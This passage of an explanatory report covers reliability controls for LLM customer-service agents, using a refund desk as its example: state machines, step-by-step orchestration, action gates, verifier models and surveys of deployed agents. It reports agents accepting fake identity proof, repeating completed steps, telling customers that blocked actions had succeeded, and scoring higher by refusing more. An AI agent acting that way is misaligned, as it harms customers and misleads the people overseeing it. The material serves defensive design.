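If the software left out the second action, the approval for the headphones could authorise a refund for the lamp. If a customer adds a goal by asking to return both items, the procedure must specify whether the $200 limit applies to each item or to the total. The graph also needs a transition back to state 2 from every state before the payment. If the customer changes their mind after the payment, that is a new case.

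Some corrections don't require the agent to move to another state. Balaji and colleagues describe a customer who gives "salaried" as an income category and then corrects it to "self-employed". Their agent collected the income details again in the same state, because that state had all the tools for the task. A traditional phone menu would typically have made the caller start again.

Models often handle interruptions badly when they have to keep track of their own place in a procedure. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma et al., 2026) tested 27 configurations of speech models on simulated business calls in which the customer interrupts the agent in the middle of a step. An LLM judge passed between 40% and 70% of the recoveries, depending on the model. In one failure, the agent accepted a correction to an email address but lost track of the summary it had been about to send there. Other failures were only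 clumsy, such as restarting a sentence after the caller said "mm-hm", so the failure rates overstate how often an agent loses its place.

### Handing out one step at a time

Schabert and Peters ran the largest test of letting software keep track of the current step, with 15,475 trials on 13 domains of SOP-Bench and four open models. All the trials used their rewritten procedures. In half of the design, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other half, a server gave the model one step at a time, releasing the next after the model had carried out the current step and reported the result.

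A run counted as adherent if the agent called at least half of the tools expected for the task. The table covers the 12 domains where this measure could be applied. The last two columns show the change in percentage points from whole-procedure prompts to single steps.

| Model | Adherent, whole procedure | Adherent, single steps | Change in correct answers | Change in correct answers from adherent runs |
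|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% | 95% | +2.3 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | −2.5 | +0.4 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | −4.7 | −2.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | −3.8 | −1.7 |

Schabert and Peters call a correct answer ungrounded if the run that produced it didn't adhere to the procedure. Giving models one step at a time cut ungrounded answers from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. The effect was largest in vetting business customers, where 31–49% of each model's correct answers had been ungrounded. A company that counted only correct answers there would have concluded that the new system made Kimi K2.5 worse, because its total fell from 71 to 54 out of 90. But its correct answers from adherent runs rose from 37 to 54.

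The small model's 6.5-point gain also mostly reflects a change in how it reached its answers. Its overall share of correct answers rose by only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The three larger models gave significantly fewer correct answers when given one step at a time.

The gain in adherence is partly built into the design, since a model that can't see step 5 until it has reported on step 4 will go through more of the procedure. The gain also depends on the lenient measure of adherence. When the researchers required every expected tool, showing one step at a time lowered adherence for two models, from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. This reversal is uncertain too, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools that each task requires. When the researchers inferred the list from successful runs, the method that had supplied those runs looked better.

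Giving the agents one step at a time made them more predictable. In classifying dangerous goods, GLM 5 used six different sequences of tools when it had the whole procedure and only one when it got single steps. But each step-by-step run cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, because the system sent the growing conversation to the model again at every step.

Schabert and Peters' server did not choose between branches, but Balaji and colleagues tested a full state machine that does. Its code checks a condition such as `riskLevel == 'acceptable'` on a tool's result and selects the next state. GPT-4o mini's average score on JourneyBench rose from 0.44 with the whole procedure in the prompt to 0.65 with the state machine. The larger GPT-4o scored lower, at 0.56, with the whole procedure in the prompt.

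The state machine helped most when something went wrong. It raised GPT-4o's score from 0.51 to 0.86 when a tool failed, but made almost no difference when every tool worked and no information was missing. In one conversation, a customer couldn't provide a customer ID. GPT-4o, given the whole procedure, offered to move on to other tasks, while GPT-4o mini, in the state machine, explained that it couldn't proceed without the ID. This gain also comes partly from the setup, because the benchmark treats stopping as the right response to a failure, and a state machine stops whenever no transition applies. Observe.AI, where Balaji and colleagues work, uses the design for more than 6,000 customer calls a day.

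### Procedures as pseudo-code, shown in parts

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, gave the model more responsibility. Their software translates a procedure's conditions into pseudo-code, which looks like a program but which the model reads and carries out. A main function lists the steps for one kind of request and calls a separate function for each check. For a credit card application, part of it works like this:

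1. Collect the customer's name, assets and income, and ask for anything missing.
2. Call the function that checks whether the customer exists. It must return a verdict and the tool result that supports it.
3. If the verdict is negative, refuse and cite that result.
4. If every check holds, submit the application.

The software then shows the model only the function it is working on, called a frame. A frame averages about 570 characters, compared with roughly 10,000 for the whole procedure. When the model calls a check, the software shows that check's frame, and when the model returns a verdict, the software shows the main function again at the next line. The software doesn't block anything, so the model can still submit the application early, but the trace will show that it did.

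The tests used SOPBench (Li et al., 2025), a different benchmark from SOP-Bench, which checks whether agents carry out permitted requests and refuse forbidden ones. These are the success rates on 125 bank tasks for four of the six models:

| Model | Original text | Pseudo-code, all visible | Pseudo-code, one frame at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
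| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

Nearly all of DeepSeek's improvement came from refusals. It correctly refused 68.6% of the 86 forbidden requests with the original text, 93.0% with the pseudo-code and 100% with single frames. Its success on permitted requests barely changed. The pseudo-code adds instructions for verifying each condition, but appending those instructions to the original text raised the overall rate only to 76.8%, so how the instructions are organised seems to matter more than the added information.

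The single frames lowered the two weak models' scores by 14 and 26 points. Further tests produced similar results. Across seven domains, the frames significantly helped both DeepSeek and Qwen3.7-Plus. They hurt Qwen2.5-7B in each of the five other domains where the researchers tested it.

### Why the studies disagree about weak models

The small model in Schabert and Peters' study followed the procedure much more often when it saw one step at a time, but the weak models in Yu, Yin and colleagues' study did much worse that way. The models' weakness can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-4o mini gained 21 points with Balaji and colleagues' state machine and lost 26 in Yu, Yin and colleagues' study.

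A likely explanation is that the weak models had to move themselves through the procedure. In Balaji and colleagues' system, code moves to the next state when a tool returns a result. In *Compile, Then Page*, the software stores the position, but the model has to change it by using a separate tool to call and return from functions, so a model that doesn't return stays in the wrong frame.

Yu, Yin and colleagues tested part of this explanation by requiring the same calls and returns while leaving all the pseudo-code visible. Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.4% with this bookkeeping and 68.8% without it. GPT-4o mini passed 11 tasks that it had failed without the bookkeeping and failed 20 that it had passed, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the bookkeeping itself is not the main cause.

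With the bookkeeping, however, Qwen2.5-7B's success on permitted requests halved, from 46.2% to 23.1%, while its correct refusals rose from 79.1% to 97.7%. More than two thirds of the bank tasks call for a refusal, so a model can raise its overall score by becoming more reluctant to act. The bookkeeping may therefore have done more harm than the overall score suggests, although there were only 39 permitted requests.

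With the current frame at the top of the prompt and the full pseudo-code below it, Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.2%, almost the same as with the frame alone. Hiding the rest of the pseudo-code is therefore not the main cause either. Both weak models identified their place in the procedure nearly perfectly when asked directly, but they didn't use this information reliably during the task. GPT-4o mini, for example, often kept checking conditions after it had already completed the request.

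A combination of the two factors best fits these results. Bookkeeping mistakes do limited damage while the model works from the full text, but they matter much more when the recorded position determines which instructions come first. To test this, researchers would have to show a weak model the same frames and let code make the calls and returns. Neither study did this. The studies also measured success differently, and Ministral 3 8B is newer than both models whose performance dropped. Until someone runs that test, a company using a small model should let code move the case forward wherever possible.

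### When a model chooses the branch

Orchestration can also make a strong model worse. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One had the entire flowchart in its prompt. The other ran in LangGraph, which gave the model instructions for one step at a time. An LLM judge scored each version on 200 simulated conversations in each of three domains.

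| Domain | Steps in flowchart | Failures, whole flowchart in prompt | Failures, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated the simpler version higher on most measures and never rated LangGraph significantly higher. But here the software kept track of the current step and left the choice of branch to the model, making an extra call to it at each decision point. In insurance, misclassifying the claim at the start led to the wrong questions and then to the wrong decision on coverage. In travel, the agent sometimes looped, and in one conversation it asked the same question three times before offering any options.

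The agents also had no tools, so the study doesn't test whether orchestration prevents forbidden payments. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help with external systems or smaller models. Their results are a good reason to let code, rather than a model, choose a branch whenever it can. In the refund procedure, a model is needed to interpret consent, but code can check whether $240 is more than $200.

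### Salesforce's Agent Script

Salesforce, which sells business software, adopted orchestration for its Agentforce product after its own agents had failed in similar ways. *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* (Mui, 2026) describes a test in which an engineer offered a refund agent "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared to issue the refund. Adding more instructions to the prompt could not guarantee that the agent would verify identity, while fixed decision trees broke when customers phrased something in an unexpected way.

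Salesforce responded with Agent Script, a language it introduced in October 2025 (Salesforce, 2025). A script contains both rules that run as code and prompts for the model. A compiler turns it into an Agent Graph, a set of steps and transitions that a state machine executes. The software calls the model only where the script contains a prompt or a specific job requires it, such as working out what the customer wants. Mui recommends asking how much interpretation is acceptable at each step. None is acceptable when verifying an identity, but a lot is acceptable when asking politely for an order number.

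Salesforce's guide for software architects explains the design with a bank transfer. Code checks that the customer has supplied both accounts and an amount, that the amount is within the limit, and that the balance is sufficient. It sets a variable called `validation_passed` to true only if every check passes. Until then, the list of tools that the model receives doesn't include the transfer tool. The account numbers and the amount come from stored values, so the model can't change them in the call.

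The guide also warns of mistakes that would matter to a refund desk. If the model can set `validation_passed` itself, the check is only as reliable as the model. If the script doesn't withdraw the tool after use, the model may call it again, and a refund script could then pay twice. Code that should run after the model's turn doesn't run if a tool's result goes straight to the customer. Mui gives no failure rates from before or after the change, so Agentforce is a useful example of the design but not evidence of how well it works.

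### Showing, instructing or blocking

Software that tracks the current step can either inform the model or prevent it from acting out of turn. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared the two approaches in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In each simulated project, a user gave the agent a plan, asked for its steps out of order, cancelled one of them, and later mentioned work that was already finished. The agent had to do each requested step exactly once unless the user explicitly ordered a repeat. The software marked a step as done only when it had a receipt for the work, not when the agent claimed to have finished.

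These are the shares of ten-step projects without a single error, with 128 projects in each cell:

| What the agent gets | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B with reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| An accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction for the current request | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| The instruction, with forbidden actions blocked | 98% | 95% | 98% |

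The checklist was always right, but the agents often ignored it. In one run, an agent noted that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then did it again. At a refund desk, repeating the payment step would pay the customer twice. An explicit instruction such as "already done" helped far more than the checklist, and blocking removed most of the remaining errors. Some of the difference between the last two rows comes from strict scoring, which counted a step as done even when the agent refused to do it but quoted its completion code and work-order number. Under a more lenient rule, blocking was not significantly better than instructions for the larger model.

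Blocking works only if the software matches each message to the right step. Zhang and colleagues used a model to do this, and it was almost perfect on standard wording. When they reworded the requests, its accuracy fell to about 97.6%, or roughly one mistake in a 44-turn conversation. On these projects, success fell from 100% to 78% with blocking and from 92% to 58% with instructions. The rewording did not significantly affect agents that had only the conversation or the checklist.

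The benefit also depended on the kind of mistake the agent could make. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench, blocking forbidden changes raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such changes. In a third test, the agent had to detect when a text indicated that an earlier plan was now due. Blocking actions that the software classified as not due reduced Qwen3.6-35B's success rate from 63% to 55%, while showing the model the record raised it to 72%. The shop should therefore block on facts such as a missing approval number. When there are only signs that a customer has changed orders, the software should have the agent ask.

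### What a fixed order gives up

An agent that sees one step at a time can't prepare for later ones. In Schabert and Peters' study, correct answers from adherent runs fell by an average of 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in one of the two domains on referral fraud. Both procedures have many branches. At the refund desk, a customer might first ask whether an order from 45 days ago can still be refunded. If the agent has only the instructions for step 1, it will ask for a code and put the customer through an unnecessary identity check.

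The shop could avoid this by showing the current step first and the rest of the procedure below it. When Yu, Yin and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate over seven domains was 91.0%, compared with 88.2% when the current step wasn't marked and 92.9% when only the current step was shown. This layout keeps more than half of the gain from showing only the current step, and it lets the agent answer questions about later steps.

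Orchestration also repeats any error in the procedure. In pilot runs, Schabert and Peters found that a misplaced escalation check in the customer-service procedure made single-step delivery score 14 points lower than the full prompt. The step records showed where the runs went wrong, and another agent reordered the checks in under a minute, which cut the gap to 4 points. In a warehouse procedure, a faulty tool gave the wrong result for 41% of barcodes. The agent that worked step by step used the tool's results and scored 45%. The agent given the full procedure scored 57% because it ignored the tool and took the answer from the case data, so its higher score hid both the faulty tool and the skipped check.

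Unforeseen cases are harder because a graph contains only the transitions its designers thought of. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a service agent that recommended competitors' software. When the company banned it from mentioning any other company's product, the agent could no longer help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. A looser instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee worked better. Salesforce expects to relax its scripts as agents prove reliable. That makes sense for advice and tone, but the shop can't infer from an agent's good record whether a supervisor would approve the next refund.

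Yu, Yin and colleagues prefer advisory control because customers change their goals and supply evidence in different orders, and an agent may not recover from a wrongly blocked action. They still recommend strict checks on irreversible actions. The shop can follow both pieces of advice. If a customer gives the order number and the reason in the first message, the software can store both and skip those questions later. It only has to block the payment until the identity check, the window check, the approval and the consent are complete.

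The software also needs a way to hand the case to a person from every state. Zhang and colleagues' system could block an action but could not pass the case on, and the customer might not learn of the problem. In 70 of 86 blocked attempts by Qwen3.6-35B, the agent's message read as if it had carried out the action. When the software reported the block to the agent in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 attempts.

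Because the software tracks the state of the case, it can write the handover note from its own records: identity confirmed, headphones for $240, day 12, supervisor's approval missing, no refund paid. The note then doesn't depend on a model's summary. Sun and colleagues found that such summaries can present a firm prohibition as a formality. The staff member must be able to move the case to another state, and the software should record who moved it and why.

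## Checking an action before it takes effect

A payment system will usually carry out any refund call that includes a real order and a positive amount, whether the order is 12 days old or 45. A gate checks the order's age after the agent proposes the refund and before the system pays it. The gate can be part of a state machine, but it also works with an agent that has the whole procedure in its prompt.

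### Valid calls that break the procedure

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) applied a gate to five small and medium-sized Qwen models on τ²-bench and classified the 1,702 calls that the gate blocked. Some calls belong to more than one class.

| Why the call is forbidden | Blocked calls | Equivalent at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks authority | 572 | Refunding without the customer's consent |
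| The call has the wrong form or tool | 551 | Leaving out the amount |
| An earlier step is missing | 411 | Paying before the identity check |
| The policy never allows it | 313 | Paying a different card |

A fifth class is calls that conflict with the current records, such as cancelling a flight that has already left or refunding an order on day 45. Without the gate, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, and with it they made none. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the gate, 68.9% when it only reported blocked calls, and 70.9% when it also gave the reason.

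### The refund gate

The shop can write its gate as a rule over records:

allow = verified ∧ owner ∧ (age ≤ 30) ∧ (amount ≤ balance) ∧ (amount ≤ 200 ∨ approved) ∧ (card = original card)

Here ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". `verified` means the customer passed the identity check, and `owner` means the customer placed the order. `age` is the number of days from purchase to the first refund request, and `balance` is what the customer paid minus earlier refunds. `approved` means the approval system holds an unused approval for this order and amount.

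In Run B, the age is 12 days and the amount is $240, but no supervisor has approved the refund, so the gate blocks the call. The agent receives a result such as "Refund not issued. $240 needs a supervisor's approval and none is on file. Call `request_approval`." It can then ask the supervisor and propose the refund again. If the request came on day 45, no correction would help, so the message should tell the agent to refuse the refund. Run B also lacks the customer's consent, which this rule doesn't check.

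A few details decide whether such a rule holds up in use:

- The facts must come from records. If the agent writes "the supervisor has approved", that must not change `approved`.
- Missing data should block the payment. If the purchase date is empty, "allow only if the age is at most 30" blocks the refund, but "block if the age is over 30" lets it through. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, prefer the first form for this reason.
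- The gate needs a default for its own crashes. Sankar and colleagues' gate blocks the call when a check fails to run, which is the safer choice for payments.
- An approval should work only once. Otherwise an agent that gets a time-out and tries again may pay twice. Sankar and colleagues' gate records each call before running it, so the agent can't repeat a single-use action while the result is unknown.

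AgentSpec is a language for writing rules for such gates. According to *Think Before You Act* (2026), each rule has a trigger, predicates and an enforcement action. For step 4, the trigger would be a proposed refund, the predicates would check whether the refund exceeds $200 and lacks approval, and the enforcement action would stop the call.

### Success and violations with a gate

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools accept any well-formed call. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failed runs left the database in the wrong state without any error message, so nothing in those runs would prompt the airline to try again.

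Their four gates blocked cancellations that the fare rules forbid, wrong baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent had not read. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that succeeded five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked an action. With GPT-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

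In one task, the customer lies about the booking to get it cancelled. Agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them. In another task, the agent kept proposing the blocked call and never found a permitted alternative. Gates also gave no benefit on retail tasks, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. If the shop can put its rule inside the refund tool, it doesn't need a separate gate.

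The study doesn't report how often the agents broke the policy with and without gates. Yu, Kim and Choi measured this with a 26-billion-parameter agent, using a separate set of hand-written rules to count violations.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write calls that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Successful runs | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
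| Successful runs without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In retail, the success rate barely changed, but the number of false passes fell from 52 to 11. That gain depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single "yes" may cover several announced changes, 47.1% of retail runs were already successful and free of violations without the gate. The airline result holds under either reading, although the gated agent made only a third as many writes.

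Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the gate had no rule for. One of these clauses limits where a refund may go, much like step 6.

### Rules that block the wrong calls

A gate enforces its rule strictly even when the rule is wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

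Rules that a language model extracts from a policy need particular care. Yu, Kim and Choi's extraction turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the lookup tools needed for authentication, until the agent had authenticated the customer. Without automatic checks for such faults, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked. Models also leave out rules. Yu, Kim and Choi cite AgentSpec's results, in which rules that a model wrote for robots and similar agents had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so nearly all the rules were right but almost 30% of the necessary ones were missing.

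Replaying records of past runs through a new gate can reveal rules that block legitimate actions. For example, a telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The rule extracted from that policy instead blocked payment requests for overdue bills, and in a replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs. The refund shop can write its few rules by hand and replay a month of correctly handled refunds before turning the gate on.

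Replay doesn't settle every case. One airline rule that prohibited changes to basic economy flights also blocked cabin upgrades, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it.

### A second model that reads the conversation

Records alone cannot establish whether a user who replied "fine, whatever" agreed to an action. In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classified 43 requirements in the airline policy and found that 29 depended on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. Their system, PolicyGuard, has a second model check each write call. This verifier reads the conversation, the policy and a checklist for the tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then allows the call or blocks it with a message about what is missing.

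The table shows the share of airline tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts (pass^4). The verifier was the same model as the agent. The code guards come from an earlier system, ToolGuard. They can look up records but don't read the conversation.

| Agent | No check | Code guards | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

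With PolicyGuard, all three agents were correct on every attempt at the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. On the 26 tasks that required a write, GPT-5.4 and Gemini did no better than without it. The code guards did badly with two agents because they blocked too many legitimate changes. Outside the airline domain, PolicyGuard's gains were small, about one point each in retail and telecom.

In a version without the checklist, hiding the conversation from the verifier reduced the share of successful runs from 26% to zero on tasks that required a write.

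The verifier also made mistakes that code would have avoided. It accepted an agent's claim that a gift card covered a $192 charge, and the booking system then rejected the payment because the balance was too low. In another run, a customer wrote, "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead", and the verifier blocked the change because the reply was not literally "yes". Each check that passed took a median of 7.9 seconds with GPT-5.4 and added about one cent to the cost of a conversation. Yu, Kim and Choi's code gate took a few millionths of a second per decision.

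*Think Before You Act* combines the two approaches. Code checks the records, and a separate model answers narrow questions about the conversation. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on 50 airline tasks was 50% without checks, 57% with the model check, 68% with the code check and 72% with both. Making the agent reconsider every write left the success rate at 50%. With another agent, however, reconsidering every write helped as much as using both checks, so part of the benefit may come just from a second attempt.

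This system allows two revisions of a write call and then executes the next version without checking it, so that a mistaken check can't block the agent indefinitely. A refund desk can avoid the same problem by sending the case to staff instead of paying the refund unchecked.

### Which clauses need code, a model or a person

| What settles the clause | Refund examples | Who or what checks it |
|---|---|---|
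| Records | Order's owner, age, amount, approval on file, card | Code |
| The conversation | Consent, required disclosures, which order the customer means | A model that reads the dialogue |
| Judgement | Whether to approve $240, whether to make an exception | A person |

The shop can replace some checks of the conversation with checks of records. If the customer presses a button labelled "Refund $240 to my original card", code can check consent without interpreting a reply. Sankar and colleagues' gate handles confirmation this way, tying it to one exact proposal and accepting it only once. This doesn't work on the phone, where someone still has to interpret what the customer said.

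Before the system goes live, people should sort the conditions an automatic check can settle from those that need judgement. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examined 73 conditions from the rules of a deployed credit agent, 24 of which required judgement. All the models tested tended to overstate what an automatic check could settle. With so few conditions, the size of this bias is uncertain.

Human approval is a weaker check when people pay little attention to what they approve. A single coding task can trigger dozens of approval requests. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed agent products, warn that people start approving requests without reading them, and cite evidence that people click through more than 90% of browser security warnings. The problem may be smaller for a refund supervisor, who sees fewer and more uniform requests.

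If one refund in ten exceeds $200, the supervisor still has to decide roughly 1,000 of every 10,000 cases. The gate can reduce that load by rejecting day-45 requests before they reach the supervisor. Each request should show the supervisor the order record instead of the agent's summary. The shop can check whether supervisors still read what they approve by occasionally sending them a test request that they should decline.

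### What a checker's errors cost

Suppose the agent would break the procedure in 5% of 10,000 cases, and a checker catches 90% of violations but wrongly blocks 2% of good cases.

| | Cases | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Good cases | 9,500 | 190 | 9,310 |

The checker cuts the violation rate from 5% to 0.5% of all cases, which is five times the shop's 0.1% limit for late refunds. To meet that limit, the checker would have to catch 98% of violations. About 30% of its blocks (190 of 640) are mistakes.

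Whether the checker is worth using depends on the costs of violations and wrong blocks, and on how often the agent breaks the procedure. If each violation costs $50 and each wrong block takes $5 of staff time, the checker prevents $22,500 of losses, and its wrong blocks cost $950. With a better agent that breaks the procedure in only 5 of 10,000 cases, the same checker prevents about $225 of losses, and its wrong blocks cost about $1,000. An inaccurate checker that saves money with a weak agent can thus lose money after the shop upgrades the model. Code that compares a date with a limit doesn't have this problem if the rule and the records are right.

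### When the checker makes the same mistakes

If a second checker had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would leave only 5 violations but raise the number of wrongly blocked cases from 190 to about 376.

As with repeated votes, though, a checker built on the same model may misread "fine, whatever" just as the agent did. Let p be the share of cases the agent gets right and s the share of its errors that the checkers never catch. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives an upper limit on reliability, however many checks a company adds:

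p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With p = 95% and s = 8%, the limit is 99.58%, so about one in 240 of the cases that pass would be wrong even after a hundred checks.

The same paper cites an experiment in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when someone else presented them. Using a different model as the checker doesn't remove the problem. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a study of multiple-choice tests in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but did not remove the shared blind spot.

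A checker can help even when it is the same model as the agent. In PolicyGuard, pass^4 rose from 46% to 50% when the GPT-5.4 agent reviewed its own proposed calls, and to 58% when a separate copy of GPT-5.4 checked them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports that serious errors fell by 2.1 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced a checker identical to the agent. The 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10 points to a rise of 6, so it is unclear whether the change helped. For the shop, moving a clause from a model to code is a surer way to avoid shared errors than buying a second model.

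### What never reaches the gate

Suppose the agent wrongly tells a customer on day 12 that the refund window has closed. It proposes no payment, so the gate has nothing to block. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that this limit applies even to a perfect verifier. A verifier that runs only before write calls can guarantee that the agent follows the whole procedure only if the agent's first departure from it always occurs at such a call. The verifier doesn't check any earlier departure, and blocking a later call can't undo it.

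The PolicyGuide system runs a verifier after every customer message. The company first has a model turn the policy into a graph of steps. The verifier follows each open request through the graph, stops at the first unmet step and sends the agent instructions for what to do next. Software stores each request's position in the graph between messages.

With GPT-5.4, these were the pass^4 scores:

| Domain | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
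|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The telecom gain fits the proof, because repairing a phone involves a long series of diagnoses and instructions with few writes by the agent. On 40 telecom tasks, the agent achieved the right outcome with the right order of steps in 17.5% of runs without a check, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. The retail gain was not significant. A refund desk resembles retail more than telecom, so it may benefit little from the verifier, which costs roughly 40 cents per conversation. PolicyGuide is also advisory. It blocks the first unauthorised write after a customer message, but allows the call if the agent immediately repeats it.

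A cheaper option for the shop is to have software check each case before the agent can close it. After a payment, the agent could close the case only if it had recorded a reason. After a refusal, the agent would have to state the ground, and code would compare it with the records. For example, the code would reject "window closed" on day 12 because the window would still be open.

A call can satisfy every policy clause and still be wrong. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect write calls failed none of the policy questions, because the questions covered the airline's rules and not what the customer had asked for. An agent could also pass the refund gate while refunding the lamp when the customer returned the headphones, so the consent message should name the item as well as the amount.

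A gate on tool calls also does not cover what the agent tells the customer. An agent can promise a refund without issuing one, and PolicyGuard does not check such promises. The shop could have a model review every message, but this would cause more delay and more mistaken blocks. For the most important statement, the refund confirmation, the shop can use ordinary software that sends it only after the payment succeeds and copies the item, amount and card from the payment record.

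## Running the system and learning from failures

A gate stops only the faults somebody foresaw. Real customers will trigger others, so the shop also needs a way to notice those faults and stop the agent before it repeats them.

### What companies run today

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Only 86 of the 306 described a system in production or on trial. Every question was optional, so most results come from even fewer answers.

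| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps or fewer before a person steps in | 68% | 60 surveyed systems |
| Fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 surveyed systems |
| People check whether outputs are correct | 74% | 31 surveyed systems |
| An LLM judge checks them | 52% | 31 surveyed systems |
| Fixed rules check them | 42% | 31 surveyed systems |
| The team defined the workflow in advance | 80% | 20 interviewed teams |
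| No set of test cases with expected outputs | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 68% therefore represents about 41 systems. The teams said they had deliberately limited the steps, partly because longer plans are less predictable. Employees were the main users of 52% of the systems, and outside customers were the main users of 40%. Several teams released their agents to colleagues first, because mistakes do less harm inside the organization and someone is available to catch them.

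Using agents to handle refunds is riskier, because they deal with customers and move money, but shops can already buy them. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business has added such agents to its customer-service product.

The respondents were volunteers, many from the researchers' own networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as fixed estimates for the whole industry.

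*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents at organisations with autonomous agents, 56% either allowed some production changes without human review or were building towards it within a year, compared with 75% in VentureBeat's July survey. The 56% combines the 32% that already allowed such changes for particular low-risk agents or changes and the 24% that planned to. A production change here means new code or a change to a live system, released after passing only automated tests, so the figures don't cover actions such as paying a customer's refund.

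Each survey drew its own self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group made the final decision on buying AI (53%, up from 44%), but the share also fell among these decision-makers, from 88% to 61%. About 118 of the 140 August respondents worked at organisations with autonomous agents, and even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The fall probably reflects a real change among the people who answered, but these surveys can't establish whether the same change happened elsewhere.

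### Why reliability in the field is poorly known

Companies tend to publish figures on speed and volume. L'Oréal's AI tools cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L'Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). To issue a discount code, advisers used to click through about 15 screens in ten minutes, and now they type a prompt. But handling time doesn't show whether the customer was entitled to the code.

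Another popular measure is the resolution rate, the share of conversations that the agent closes without staff. Run B, in which the agent paid $240 without approval or consent, would count as resolved. So would a refund paid on day 45, and the customer would not complain about it. A wrong refusal also counts as resolved if the customer gives up.

Pricing may push in the same direction. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The vendor therefore earns nothing when its AI agent hands over a case it should not handle, although the policy seems fair to the buyer.

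Many companies probably have no adherence figure to publish. Only 13 of the 31 systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues used rule-based checks, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test cases. Feedback can also come very late. One team learned of its AI insurance agent's errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals. The researchers relied on what teams told them, and are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems. The company studied by Stoianov and colleagues is an exception, since the study reports its rate of critical errors as well as its resolution rate.

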